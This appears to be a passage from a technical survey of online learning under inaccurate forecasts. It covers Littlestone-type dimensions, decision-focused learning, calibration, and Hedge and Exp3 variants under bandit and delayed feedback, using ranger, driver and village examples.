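Suppose the park has three gates and three gangs of poachers, and each gang always uses its own gate. A different gang comes in each of three seasons, but the ranger doesn't know the order. She earns 1 if she patrols the gate that season's gang uses and 0 otherwise. The possible orders form the same class as the earlier road closures with three roads, so the Littlestone dimension is 2.

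A ranger who patrols the gate she forecasts therefore loses 2. The payoff-aware algorithm spreads its patrols:

| Season | Gangs still possible | Probability of patrolling each of their gates | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| second | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| third | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The total is 7/6, the same as the weight at the top of the tree. Each branch from the top leads to a point of weight 1/2, and an even split over the three gates minimizes today's largest possible loss, which is then 2/3, so the weight at the top is 2/3 + 1/2.

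With n gangs and n seasons, the ranger loses 1 − 1/k whenever k gangs are still possible. These losses add up to n − H_n, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, compared with n − 1 mistakes. For n = 7 the total is 4.4, the same as the expected number of mistakes found earlier for a forecaster who randomizes over seven road closures. The two agree because the ranger always loses exactly 1 by patrolling the wrong gate. No mistake is therefore harmless, and the whole reduction comes from hedging. The reduction is proportionally large for three gangs but modest for a hundred, where the regret is 94.8 against 99 mistakes.

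### The best forecaster can be the wrong one

The Standard Optimal Algorithm minimizes the worst-case number of mistakes, which can cause avoidable losses. Balcan and colleagues show this in an example with four seasons and three gangs. The ranger again patrols the north or the south and earns 1 if she picks the side the gang enters from.

- In seasons 1 and 2, gangs 1 and 2 come from the north and gang 3 from the south.
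- In season 3, every gang comes from the north.
- In season 4, gang 1 comes from the north and the other two from the south.

The hypothesis class has eight rules. In six of them, the three gangs each come once in seasons 1 to 3, in any order, and gang 3 returns in season 4. In the other two, gang 3 comes in season 1, gangs 1 and 2 come in seasons 2 and 3 in either order, and gang 2 returns in season 4. Gang 1 never comes in season 4, so the right patrol in seasons 3 and 4 is certain from the start, and wrong forecasts can matter only in seasons 1 and 2.

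Suppose season 1 comes first. If the gang is 1 or 2, two rules remain, and nature can force one more mistake. If it is gang 3, four rules remain. They cover every combination of gang 1 or 2 in season 2 with gang 2 or 3 in season 4, so nature can force two more mistakes. The Standard Optimal Algorithm therefore forecasts gang 3, and the ranger patrols the south. Nature sends gang 1, and she loses 1. In season 2 the gang can be 2 or 3, which come from different sides, so nature makes her patrol the wrong side again, bringing her regret to 2.

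The payoff-aware algorithm ignores the uncertainty about season 4. It patrols the north with probability 3/4 in season 1. If gang 1 or 2 comes, the ranger loses 1/4 now and at most 1/2 in season 2. If gang 3 comes, she loses 3/4 now and nothing later, since gangs 1 and 2 both use the north in season 2. Her regret is therefore at most 3/4. Even without hedging, she could keep her regret to at most 1 by patrolling the north in season 1. So half of the Standard Optimal Algorithm's regret comes from guarding against mistakes that don't lower her payoff.

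### When no rule is always right

The Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension assumes that some rule is always right, and Balcan and colleagues leave open the case where none is. *A Combinatorial Characterization of Supervised Online Learnability* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) covers part of that case, with a single learner who knows her loss function, which can be any bounded one. Its sequential minimax dimension at scale γ, written D(γ) here, is the largest number of rounds in which nature can make her expected loss exceed that of a single rule by at least γ each time, however she plays. Mistakes that raise her loss by less than γ therefore don't count. If the loss is 1 for every wrong forecast and 0 for every right one, D(γ) equals the Littlestone dimension for all γ up to 1/2.

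Nature can force a regret of γ D(γ) for every γ. When losses lie between 0 and 1, the learner can keep her regret below

γT + D(γ) + 4 √( D(γ) T ln T )

for whichever γ makes this smallest. If the payoffs depend only on the type and the strategies, the ranger can apply this result by turning every rule into a policy, "play the best patrol against the type this rule gives". The two bounds can be far apart, because the lower one need not grow with T. They settle whether the ranger can learn, but they don't give her exact regret as the Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension does.

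### Training a forecaster on decisions

People usually fit a forecaster for accuracy and then optimize as if the forecast were true. Decision-focused learning instead trains the forecaster to improve the decisions it leads to. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) shows that, for a single decision-maker, the gradient for decision quality is the gradient for squared error with the parts of the error that don't affect the decision removed.

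Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025), in *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, extend the idea to costs that change from round to round. A small change in the forecaster's parameters usually leaves the decision unchanged and occasionally flips it, so the gradient is either zero or undefined. They smooth the decision to get a usable gradient. When the decision is a mixed strategy, one way to smooth it gives Hedge's formula, with forecast costs in place of past costs. They bound the regret against the best fixed parameters and against parameters that change over time, assuming that near-ties between decisions are rare.

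Opponents complicate the problem. In *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026) study a player who forecasts the state and plays her part of an equilibrium for the state she forecast. The other players know the true state and respond to what she does.

In the first example, a ranger guards nine cells. If a cell has s animals and she patrols it with probability α, then an attack there gives her an expected payoff of s(2α − 1) and gives the poacher the negative of that. The center cell actually has three animals, two cells have none, and the other six have one each.

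| Forecast | Distance from the truth | Patrol | Poacher attacks | Ranger's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the truth | 0 | 7/19 in the center, 2/19 in each cell with one animal | any cell with animals | −0.79 |
| one animal in every cell | 2.4 | 1/9 in every cell | the center | −2.33 |
| nine animals in the center, none elsewhere | 6.5 | more than half in the center | a cell with one animal | between −0.83 and −1 |

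The last forecast is much less accurate than the one before it, yet it gives the ranger a higher payoff because it sends the ranger to the cell where an attack would do the most harm. The same mismatch between accuracy and payoff can occur with a single decision-maker, although Handina and colleagues write that it has no analogue there. If the pass will cost a driver 0.5 and the valley 0.4, a forecast of 0.44 and 0.45 sends her over the pass, while a much less accurate forecast of 0.9 and 0.1 sends her through the valley, which costs less.

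Handina and colleagues also argue that in large games small errors often shift the attack to another target. Under certain conditions, when there are many cells, at least about half of all patrol plans lie very close to a plan that draws the attack elsewhere. But the conditions require each cell to have its own partner cell, which the ranger patrols fairly often whenever the poacher attacks the original cell. Patrol games can easily violate this. For example, if three cells are equally valuable, the poacher may attack cell 1 when the ranger stays in cell 2 and also when she stays in cell 3, so cell 1 has no such partner.

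Their experiments do show that a more accurate forecaster can lead to a much worse payoff. They trained forecasters on GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park and tested them on 396 days against a simulated poacher who knows the true state. With the forecaster trained for accuracy, the average error was 0.110 and the ranger's payoff was −0.831 a day. Another method alternated between training for accuracy and training on the ranger's payoff, and kept only versions that raised the payoff on held-out data. Its error was about four times as large, at 0.458, but the ranger's payoff was −0.173. In a similar game with 123 subway stations in Manhattan, the same method raised the defender's payoff from −13.6 to −12.6, which cut the loss by about 8%, compared with 79% in the park.

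### When a wrong forecast beats the truth

In the patrol game, the leader can't gain from a wrong forecast, because a correct one already leads her to commit to the strategy that maximizes her payoff once the follower responds, apart from ties. Handina and colleagues therefore need a different kind of play for their second example, in which a player does better by misjudging the state.

Two villages clear a shared road, and each chooses an effort between 0 and 1. If village A chooses a and village B chooses b, A's payoff is b − (a − b)²/2, so A gains from B's work and loses when their efforts differ. B's payoff is −(b − a/2 − 1/4)²/2, so B always chooses b = a/2 + 1/4. These are the payoffs in the true state, where there is no inspector. In the other possible state, an inspector heavily fines A for any effort below 3/4, and nothing else changes.

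| What village A does | a | b | A's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| forecasts correctly and plays the Nash equilibrium | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| wrongly forecasts an inspector and plays that state's Nash equilibrium | 3/4 | 5/8 | 0.617 |
| forecasts correctly and commits with B's response in mind | 1 | 3/4 | 0.719 |
| wrongly forecasts an inspector, but B stays at 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.469 |

The mistake helps A because it makes A work harder, and B responds by working harder too. In effect, the false forecast commits A to a level of effort it would not otherwise choose. If A understood how B responds, it could commit openly and do even better without the mistake. If B doesn't respond, the mistake costs A money.

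This profitable mistake still gives village A regret, because regret is calculated with the other player's moves held fixed. A's best response to b = 5/8 would have been an effort of 5/8, so its regret is 1/128 per round, or about 78 over 10,000 rounds. Yet A earns about 1,172 more over those rounds than in the equilibrium where it has no regret. So a bound on how much wrong forecasts add to regret does not bound how much they reduce the player's earnings.

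### Several learners at once

No payoff-aware dimension seems to be known for the setting of Capitaine and colleagues, where several players forecast the state and learn their costs at the same time. Balcan and colleagues list even the case of several followers as open. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) treats several followers, but they only respond to the leader's current strategy, so there is still one learner. *Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning* (2021) covers learning in games, but its hypothesis class is a player's own set of actions, not a set of rules for forecasting a state.

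Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, come closest to a general measure of how hard learning is with several players. In their model, one central algorithm controls every player and looks for an equilibrium of an unknown game. Their Multi-Agent Decision-Estimation Coefficient measures how far from equilibrium the players may still be in games that the data can't yet tell apart. It determines the number of rounds needed only up to a square, and they prove that no measure can do better if it uses only the payoffs and how hard each pair of candidate games is to tell apart. Two families of zero-sum games can be identical in both respects, yet finding an equilibrium to within 0.01 takes on the order of 100 rounds in one family and 10,000 in the other, up to logarithmic factors.

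The harm from one player's wrong forecast also depends on the other players' forecasts. Suppose many drivers share two roads, and x is the share of them on the pass. On icy mornings, the travel time is 0.5 + 0.5x on the pass and 0.25 + 0.5(1 − x) in the valley. The drivers have learned to take the pass with probability 1/4 when it is icy, which makes both travel times 0.625. On clear mornings, the pass is so much faster that everybody takes it.

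If one driver mistakes an icy morning for a clear one, she takes the pass and loses 0.625, the same as she would have lost in the valley. Her mistake is harmless because the other drivers have split so that both roads give the same loss. But if the drivers share a forecaster, they all make the same mistake and each loses 1 on the pass. A driver who was the only one to forecast ice would have lost about 0.44 on average, so the mistake adds about 0.56 to each driver's loss.

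An earlier section showed that a shared forecaster improves the guarantees, because the players' mistakes then fall on the same days. Here, sharing a forecaster makes those mistakes harmful. The drivers' hypothesis classes and the payoffs are the same in both cases, so a dimension that measured the harm from mistakes would also have to account for how the players' errors coincide and what the other players have learned to do.

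## What should a player do if forecasts never become accurate?

If a driver's thermometer gives too little information about the road, she will misjudge the road on the same share of mornings however long she drives. If she uses one learner for each realized state, those mistakes may keep causing losses forever, because none of the learners learns how unreliable her forecasts are. She can avoid this by changing the record each learner learns from.

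### A safe action that the learners overlook

Suppose clear and icy mornings are equally common, and her forecast is right 80% of the time in either case. Taking the pass gives her a loss of 0 when it is clear and 1 when it is icy, and taking the valley gives the reverse. She can also take the train, for a loss of 0.1 in any weather.

On clear mornings the pass always beats the train, so the copy for clear mornings learns to take the pass, while the copy for icy mornings learns to take the valley. But on one morning in five she uses the wrong copy and loses 1, for an average loss of 0.2 per morning, twice the loss from taking the train. More experience doesn't help. If she uses Hedge with the learning rate that suits 10,000 mornings (about 0.021), her expected loss falls to about 0.165 after 500 mornings, while the copies still put some probability on the train, then climbs back to 0.2 as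 they learn to avoid it.

Suppose she keeps one copy of Hedge for each forecast. Each morning she acts through the copy for her forecast and then updates that copy, whatever the state turned out to be. On mornings when she forecasts a clear road, the pass costs 0.2 on average, the valley 0.8 and the train 0.1, so this copy learns to take the train, as does the copy for "ice". Over 10,000 mornings her expected total cost is about 1,105, compared with about 1,960 if she keeps one copy per realized state.

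The table shows the cost per morning once the copies have learned, for different levels of accuracy.

| Forecasts that are right | One copy per realized state | One copy per forecast | A single copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the copies for each forecast learn to do the opposite of what the forecast suggests.

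In the earlier five-morning example, updating the copy she had used to choose her action did harm, because it mixed an icy morning into what the clear copy had learned. That wrong forecast was an accident, but here the forecast is wrong every fifth morning, so she can use the mixed record to predict what will happen on mornings that look clear.

### The guarantee

The proof is the one for players who see the state, with the forecast in place of the state. With m possible forecasts and costs between 0 and 1, it gives

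total cost ≤ cost of the best map from forecasts to actions + √(2 m T ln K).

With two forecasts, three actions and 10,000 mornings, the last term is about 210. The bound doesn't depend on the number of mistakes L, so it holds however accurate the forecasts are. The driver doesn't need to learn the true state afterwards, because the copies use only the costs. She could also keep a copy for each value of anything else she observes before acting, such as the thermometer reading, though this would increase m and therefore the last term.

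If every player learns this way, average play approaches an equilibrium too. In the example, no player could save more than 0.021 per morning by committing in advance to a rule for choosing actions based on its own forecasts.

### Which benchmark is fairer?

The best map from forecasts to actions takes the train every morning, for a total loss of 1,000. The benchmark for contextual regret, which Capitaine and colleagues use, picks the right road for the true state and loses 0. The driver who runs one copy of her algorithm per forecast loses about 1,105. Her regret is therefore about 105 against the first benchmark and about 1,105 against the second, where it grows in proportion to T. Which methods count as having no regret depends on the benchmark.

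When the covariates leave the state uncertain, the map from forecasts is the fairer benchmark, because the other one relies on information that nobody had. But a bad forecaster can do well against it. If the driver forecasts "clear" every morning, any map from forecasts gives the same action every morning, so she can have no regret even if she ignores a thermometer that would have revealed the state. Contextual regret is fairer when some rule could have forecast the state almost perfectly, because learning that rule is then part of the task.

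*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) illustrates the problem of lenient benchmarks with the tortoise and the hare. If both have an hour to cover a mile, the tortoise has to hurry, while the hare can take a nap. The paper's definition of contextual regret allows any covariates, and the benchmark must respond the same way whenever the covariates are the same. The two benchmarks above are special cases, where one uses the forecast as the covariate and the other uses the true state.

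One copy per forecast also protects the driver against the stricter benchmark. Take the benchmark's action for each state and use it whenever she forecasts that state. This is a map from forecasts to actions. It costs the same as the benchmark when the forecast is right, and at most 1 more when it is wrong. The best map is at least as good, so

contextual regret ≤ √(2 m T ln K) + L.

Plain Hedge with one copy per realized state has the same bound, so switching to one copy per forecast doesn't change the driver's worst-case guarantee against arbitrary opponents.

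Wrong forecasts may slow her learning. In the example, costs never change within a state, so optimistic Hedge learns each state almost immediately. But in the copy for the forecast "clear", the cost of the pass switches between 0 and 1 on 32% of consecutive visits, because wrong forecasts keep sending icy mornings to that copy. The squared changes add up to about 3,200 over 10,000 mornings, compared with 2 for one copy per state, and the fast rates no longer hold.

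Keeping one copy per forecast also does worse when the mistakes stop. Suppose the forecasts are coin tosses for 1,000 mornings and perfect for the next 9,000. The per-forecast copies learn to take the train, and the pass and the valley need about 4,000 mornings of perfect forecasts to catch up. With plain Hedge in every copy, the driver's total is about 600 with one copy per forecast and about 390 with one copy per realized state.

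### Forecasting a probability

The forecast "clear" hides what the driver most needs to know, which is how far she can trust it. A forecaster can instead announce a probability of ice. Such forecasts are calibrated if ice forms on 70% of the mornings with a forecast of 70%, on 20% of those with a forecast of 20%, and so on. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, use the standard measure of how far forecasts fall short of this:

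calibration error = Σ_p | (icy mornings with forecast p) − p × (all mornings with forecast p) |.

If ice forms on 720 of 1,000 mornings with a forecast of 70%, that value of p adds 20.

In the example, a calibrated forecaster with the same thermometer would announce 20% on half the mornings and 80% on the other half. If the probability of ice is p, the average loss is p on the pass and 1 − p in the valley. The driver should take the pass if p is below 10%, the valley if it is above 90%, and the train otherwise. If she knows the loss from each action in each state, she takes the train from the first morning and has nothing to learn.

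A player who acts on calibrated forecasts as if they were true has no regret. On mornings with forecast p, she chooses the action with the lowest expected cost at p. If ice forms on exactly the share p of those mornings, that action also has the lowest average cost. When costs lie between 0 and 1, each icy morning too many or too few changes the difference in total cost between two actions by at most 2. Her regret against the best map from forecasts to actions is therefore at most twice the calibration error. This bound does not depend on the number of actions, and it also holds for anyone else who acts on the same forecasts.

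A calibrated forecaster may still know very little. In the example, a forecaster who announces 50% every morning is calibrated, but if there were no train, a driver who relied on those forecasts would lose 0.5 per morning instead of 0.2.

### How a forecaster can stay calibrated

Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic forecaster can stay calibrated against every sequence of states. If nature can work out the forecast, it can send ice whenever the forecast chance of ice is below 50% and a clear road otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least one half, so the calibration error over T rounds is at least T/2. Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomizes can keep the error to order T^(2/3) whatever states nature chooses, as long as nature chooses each state without seeing that round's random draw.

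The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing rounding error against random variation. Suppose the forecaster knows each morning's true probability of ice and rounds it to one of N values. Rounding adds an error of at most T/(2N). Chance adds at most about √(NT)/2, because the number of icy mornings at each value differs randomly from its expectation. The sum is smallest when N is of order T^(1/3), which gives an error of order T^(2/3). A minimax argument then shows that some randomizing forecaster does as well without knowing the probabilities.

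The exponent remained 2/3 for more than two decades, until Dagan and co-authors lowered it by an unspecified amount in 2025. Dai and Fishelson obtained the first explicit value below 2/3, about 0.6629. Ignoring constants, this lowers the error at 10,000 rounds from 464 to 449. The minimax argument doesn't produce an efficient method, but *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) constructs a forecaster that runs in polynomial time and also has an exponent below 2/3.

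A deterministic forecaster can achieve a weaker form of calibration that judges nearby forecasts together. Nature's trick works because forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% count as unrelated. If ice follows every forecast of 49.9% and a clear road follows every forecast of 50.1%, in equal numbers, the two groups together are almost perfectly calibrated. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) uses one such property, continuous calibration, for players whose responses change gradually with the forecast. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that for a closely related measure the error must still grow at least like √T.

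### Calibrated players and a calibrated designer

In a game, the payoff of an action depends on the other players as well as on the weather. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) has each player forecast the other player's action and choose the best response. If both players' forecasts are calibrated, the frequencies of joint play approach the set of correlated equilibria. This is a stronger result than Hedge's, which is convergence to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Calibration ensures that, on the rounds in which a player chose a given action, no other action would have been better on average, which is what a correlated equilibrium requires.

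The result needs a fixed rule for breaking ties. In matching pennies, suppose both players forecast a 50% chance of heads every round. Both are then indifferent, so suppose they both choose heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. Their forecasts are calibrated, but the player who wants the coins to differ loses every round, so their play is not a correlated equilibrium. Foster and Vohra also show that calibrated players can reach every correlated equilibrium in almost every game, so calibration alone doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium.

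Camara and colleagues use a calibrated forecast of the state itself. In one example, a drug company designs a trial for each new drug, and a regulator sees the result and decides whether to approve the drug. Both learn the drug's true quality afterwards. The standard theory assumes that both know in advance the probability that a drug is good. If that probability is 1/3, the company's best trial recommends approval for every good drug and for half of the bad ones. A recommended drug is then good with probability 1/2, so the regulator may as well approve it, and 2/3 of all drugs are approved.

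Camara and colleagues replace the known probability with a calibrated forecast, and the company chooses a trial that still works if the regulator's responses are slightly suboptimal. The company's average regret then includes a miscalibration term that shrinks like T^(−1/4). This term grows exponentially with the number of states because the forecaster has to choose from a grid of probability distributions over them.

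### Accurate only where it matters

Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, avoid this growth by requiring less than calibration. The driver forecasts the cost of every action and takes the one with the lowest forecast. If we group the rounds by whether she takes the pass, the valley or the train, her forecasts need to be right on average only within each group. The action she takes in a group has the lowest forecast cost in every round of that group. Since the forecasts are right on average there, it also has the lowest actual cost on average, so she has no swap regret.

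With K actions there are only K such groups, however many states there are. The method keeps total swap regret to order √(K T ln(KT)), close to the best possible rate. Noarov and colleagues point out that full calibration can't reach a √T rate even with two states. A player can also add groups that depend on what she sees before acting, such as the mornings when her thermometer reads below freezing and she takes the train.

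One set of forecasts can serve many people, because the regret bound grows only logarithmically with the number of different cost functions. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) covers every possible decision-maker when the forecasts are of one or two numbers. With two states, the probabilities at which an action is best always form an interval, such as 10% to 90% for the train. So if a forecaster is right on average over every interval, nobody who acts on the forecasts has much swap regret.

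### Several forecasters at once

Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, study a decision-maker who sees several calibrated forecasts. Their opening example, carried over to the driver, has two weather services and 9,000 mornings:

| Mornings | First service's probability of ice | Second service's probability of ice | Actual share of icy mornings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
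| 1 to 3,000 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3,001 to 6,000 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 6,001 to 9,000 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Both services are calibrated. A driver who follows only one of them should take the train every morning, for a total of 900. A driver who looks at both can take the pass in the middle period, which lowers her total to 600. If she knows that the services are calibrated, she can work out the last column from the other two without seeing the road. Calibration usually leaves several possibilities open, and Guo and colleagues then choose the rule with the best worst case.

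When the decision-maker learns the state after each round, Guo and colleagues keep one copy of Hedge for each combination of forecasts. Their guarantee is the one derived above, with m as the number of combinations. The driver has four possible combinations, so she loses at most 281 more than the best rule, or 881 in total. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of services. With ten services and three possible reports from each, there are 59,049 combinations, and the bound guarantees nothing until she has driven for about 130,000 mornings.

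### Using both kinds of learner

No published algorithm seems to combine copies for realized states with copies for forecasts, but full-information feedback makes it easy. The driver runs both sets side by side and updates both every morning. She then treats the two resulting strategies as two experts and chooses between them with another copy of Hedge. For costs between 0 and 1, her total is at most

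the smaller of the two totals + √(T ln 2 / 2).

Over 10,000 mornings, the last term is 59. She loses at most about 1,164 in the example where the forecasts are right 80% of the time, and at most about 449 in the one where they become perfect after 1,000 mornings.

This extra regret matters when one set of learners has almost no regret. In the alternating game with ten wrong forecasts, the copies for realized states have a total regret of at most 13.3, so adding 59 would cancel their advantage. If the driver expects such a low total, she can set the learning rate of the upper Hedge to about 0.3, which reduces the extra regret to about 5. Separately, the fast rates for games in which everyone learns rely on each player's strategy changing in a controlled way, and no proof covers a player who also shifts between two sets of learners.

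In a closer combination, the driver would separately record the average cost of each action in each state and how often each state follows each forecast. After the forecast "clear", she would expect the pass to cost 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the train to cost 0.1, so she would take the train. Each morning would then improve her cost estimates for every forecast, not just the one she made.

This method assumes that costs depend on the state but not on the forecast, which can be false in a game. If the other drivers rely on the same weather service and it predicts ice on a morning that turns out clear, the valley is crowded and the pass is empty. A copy for the forecast "ice" records this, but an average over all clear mornings does not show it.

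## What changes when players see less, or there are too many states to list?

At the end of every round, POMWU needs to receive the true state and the cost of every action. A driver without a navigation service may know only how long her own route took, and she may hear about the ice days later or never. POMWU also needs a list of states short enough for each one to recur. Costs in this section run from 0 to 1, so a wrong forecast adds at most 1 to a player's cost. Doubling a bound converts it to costs between −1 and 1.

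### Seeing only the chosen action's cost

Learning theorists call this bandit feedback, and the usual remedy is importance weighting. If the driver took route a with probability p(a) and incurred a cost of ℓ(a), she estimates that route's cost as ℓ(a)/p(a) and the cost of every other route as 0. These estimates are right on average. If a route costs 0.5 and she takes it one morning in ten, its estimate is 5 on that morning and 0 on the other nine, which averages 0.5. The algorithm Exp3 is Hedge with these estimates in place of the actual costs.

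The estimates have high variance, which raises the regret bound. The proof for Hedge contains the term (η/2) Σ_a p(a) ĉ(a)², where ĉ(a) is the cost the algorithm uses. With true costs, this term is at most η/2. With estimates, ĉ(a)² equals ℓ(a)²/p(a)² with probability p(a) and 0 otherwise, so the term averages (η/2) Σ_a ℓ(a)², which can reach ηK/2. With the best learning rate, the bound is then √(2KT ln K). For five routes and 10,000 mornings, this is 401, compared with 179 under full information.

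A driver who always knows the state can run a separate copy of Exp3 for each state, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) do in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. Her regret is then at most √(2mKT ln K), and no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(mKT) if enough of the states occur often.

A wrong forecast can make the estimated cost of a route very large, because the driver draws her route from one copy and updates another. Suppose the ice copy takes the valley with probability 0.99 and the clear copy takes it with probability 0.001. On an icy morning the driver forecasts a clear road, so she draws her route from the clear copy. If she takes the valley and its cost is 0.3, the unbiased estimate of that cost is 0.3/0.001 = 300. With a typical learning rate of 0.012, this one trip lowers the ice copy's probability of taking the valley from 0.99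 to about 0.73. In the proof, the variance term can reach η/2 times 990 instead of η/2 times 2. Dividing by the ice copy's own probabilities would avoid the huge estimate but introduce a bias. The pass, which she takes almost every time she makes this mistake, would look about a hundred times as costly as it is.

The simple solution is to skip the update whenever the forecast was wrong, which she can do because she learns the state after acting. The bound follows in three steps:

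1. The copy for state z learns only on mornings when z was both the forecast and the true state. It chose the route on all of those mornings, so it is an ordinary Exp3 algorithm. If there are n of them, its expected regret against any fixed route is at most ln K/η + ηKn/2.
2. The m copies together learn on at most T mornings. Adding up their bounds and choosing the best η gives √(2mKT ln K).
3. On each of the other L mornings, the driver pays at most 1 more than the benchmark.

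So her expected contextual regret is at most √(2mKT ln K) + L, or 2√(2mKT ln K) + 2L for costs between −1 and 1. With five routes, five states, 10,000 mornings and 100 mistakes, the second bound is about 1,994, compared with 1,002 under full information. If the forecaster never forecasts a state correctly, that state's copy stays untrained. The driver still uses the untrained copy to choose a route when she wrongly forecasts that state, but L already includes those mornings.

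The bound holds only if nature and the other drivers make their choices for the morning without seeing which route she drew. Otherwise, whether she skips the update could depend on her route, which would bias the estimates. The bound also compares her, on average, with each rule fixed in advance. If other drivers react to her past routes, the best rule in hindsight depends on which routes she happened to draw, and her expected regret against it can be larger. Adding a small constant to the probability in the denominator limits the size of the estimates and gives a similar bound that holds with high probability, even when other drivers react this way.

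The twin argument doesn't work here, because a twin who took another road would have seen another cost. The driver can avoid this problem by running one copy of the algorithm per forecast, as she does when forecasts stay inaccurate. Each copy learns only from routes it chose itself, so she skips no rounds and never needs to know the state. Her contextual regret has the same bound, √(2mKT ln K) + L.

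Faster rates are harder to achieve. Optimistic learners rely on good guesses of the next cost, and *Taking a hint* (2020) studies how much these help under bandit feedback. A learner without contexts can keep regret to about the square root of the guesses' total error, but good guesses help less when there are contexts. In a game, a player's observed cost also varies with the other players' random draws, even if nobody changes strategy. Capitaine and colleagues expect their results to extend to bandit feedback but do not prove it.

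### When the state comes late

If the driver doesn't know yesterday's state, she can't do POMWU's update, because she can't tell which copy should receive the costs. If she sees all the travel times immediately but learns the state τ mornings late, she can add the costs to the copy for the state she forecast and move them if the forecast turns out to be wrong. This works because Hedge's weights depend only on total past costs.

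At any time, only the costs from her wrong forecasts in the last τ mornings are in the wrong copy of Hedge. Each misplaced set of costs changes the expected cost of Hedge's strategy by at most η, so each wrong forecast adds at most 1 + ητ to her regret. With five routes, five states and 10,000 mornings, η is about 0.04. If she learns the state a week late, 100 wrong forecasts add at most 128 to her regret, compared with 100 without the delay.

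A delay in seeing the costs themselves raises the regret bound more. Each copy then acts as it would have up to τ updates earlier, which adds at most ητ to the regret each morning. With the best learning rate, the bound is √(2(1 + 2τ)mT ln K) + L. A week's delay raises the first term from 401 to about 1,554.

When every player is learning, a short delay can destroy the fast rates. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, study matching pennies with optimistic learners. With a delay of a single round, the sum of the players' regrets is again of order √T. Their proof lets strategies be any numbers instead of probabilities, which makes the motion easy to describe. The strategies circle the equilibrium, and the circle's radius grows at a rate proportional to

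τ − n + 1/2,

where n is the number of times the learner counts its guess. Without delay, plain learning (n = 0) spirals outward and optimistic learning (n = 1) spirals inward. With τ = 1 and n = 1, the spiral goes outward again.

The remedy is to count the last visible cost τ + 1 times, once for each cost the player hasn't seen yet. The sum of regrets then stays below a constant of order τ² in any finite game. The unseen costs are 1, 2, …, τ + 1 rounds newer than the visible one, and these gaps add up to (τ + 1)(τ + 2)/2. The learning rate has to shrink by this factor and the regret bound grows by it. For a week's delay (τ = 7), the factor is 36.

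Counting the guess even more often can help. *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2026) studies two-player zero-sum games in which strategies can again be any numbers. If players count the last visible cost τ + 1 times, the bound on the time to reach the equilibrium grows like τ⁵. If they count it about 3τ/2 + 1 times, the bound grows like τ² log τ. Doubling a long delay multiplies the bound by 32 in the first case and by a little over 4 in the second.

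Both papers assume the delay is the same in every round. With one copy per state, the number of icy mornings missing from the ice copy depends on the recent weather, so neither result applies directly to POMWU.

### When the state stays hidden

In some games, players never learn the true state. An app that helps people stop smoking may estimate from sensor data whether the user is stressed, but it never learns whether the estimate was right. One copy per forecast still works, but it can't always compete with a benchmark that knows the state, as in the earlier example of a fair coin that decides the ice.

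Kirschner and Krause (2019), in *Stochastic Bandits with Context Distributions*, therefore compare the learner with the best response to the forecast. In each round the learner sees a probability distribution over states, and nature draws the state from it. The expected reward is linear in q known features of the action and state, with unknown weights. If the chance of ice is 30%, the learner describes the pass by 0.7 times its features on a clear morning plus 0.3 times its features on an icy one. The reward she sees equals the reward for these averaged features plus noise with mean zero, so any standard algorithm for linear rewards can learn the weights, with regret of order q√T up to logarithmic factors. If she learns the state after acting, she can use its exact features in her estimates. This removes some of the noise and lets her explore less, but the order of the bound stays the same.

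This method needs the true probabilities, which is a stronger requirement than calibration. When a learner has to estimate the distribution, the estimation errors add to the regret. In *Learning with Incomplete Context* (2025), a pretrained model fills in the missing part of the context, and the regret bound grows with the gap between the model's distribution and the true one. *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (2026) studies a hidden state that follows a Markov chain and obtains regret of order T^(3/4). This is worse than √T entirely because of the error in estimating the hidden state, which an earlier bound of order √T had left out.

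A forecast can also be a single number with an unknown error. Guo, Xu and Murphy (2023), in *Online learning in bandits with predicted context*, assume that the error averages zero and that the learner knows its variance. Ordinary regression then gives the wrong answer however much data she has. If the errors have the same variance as the true readings, for instance, the estimated slope is half the true one.

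Statisticians usually correct for measurement error by subtracting its variance, but a learner who acts on her readings can't do so directly. If she takes the pass only when her sensor shows little ice, the sensor is more likely to have read too low on those mornings, so the errors in her data for the pass no longer average zero. Guo, Xu and Murphy remove this bias by dividing each observation by the probability with which she chose that action. In one of their simulations, the average regret per round was 0.21 with this correction, 0.39 with the usual one, and 0.72 for a standard algorithm that ignores the error.

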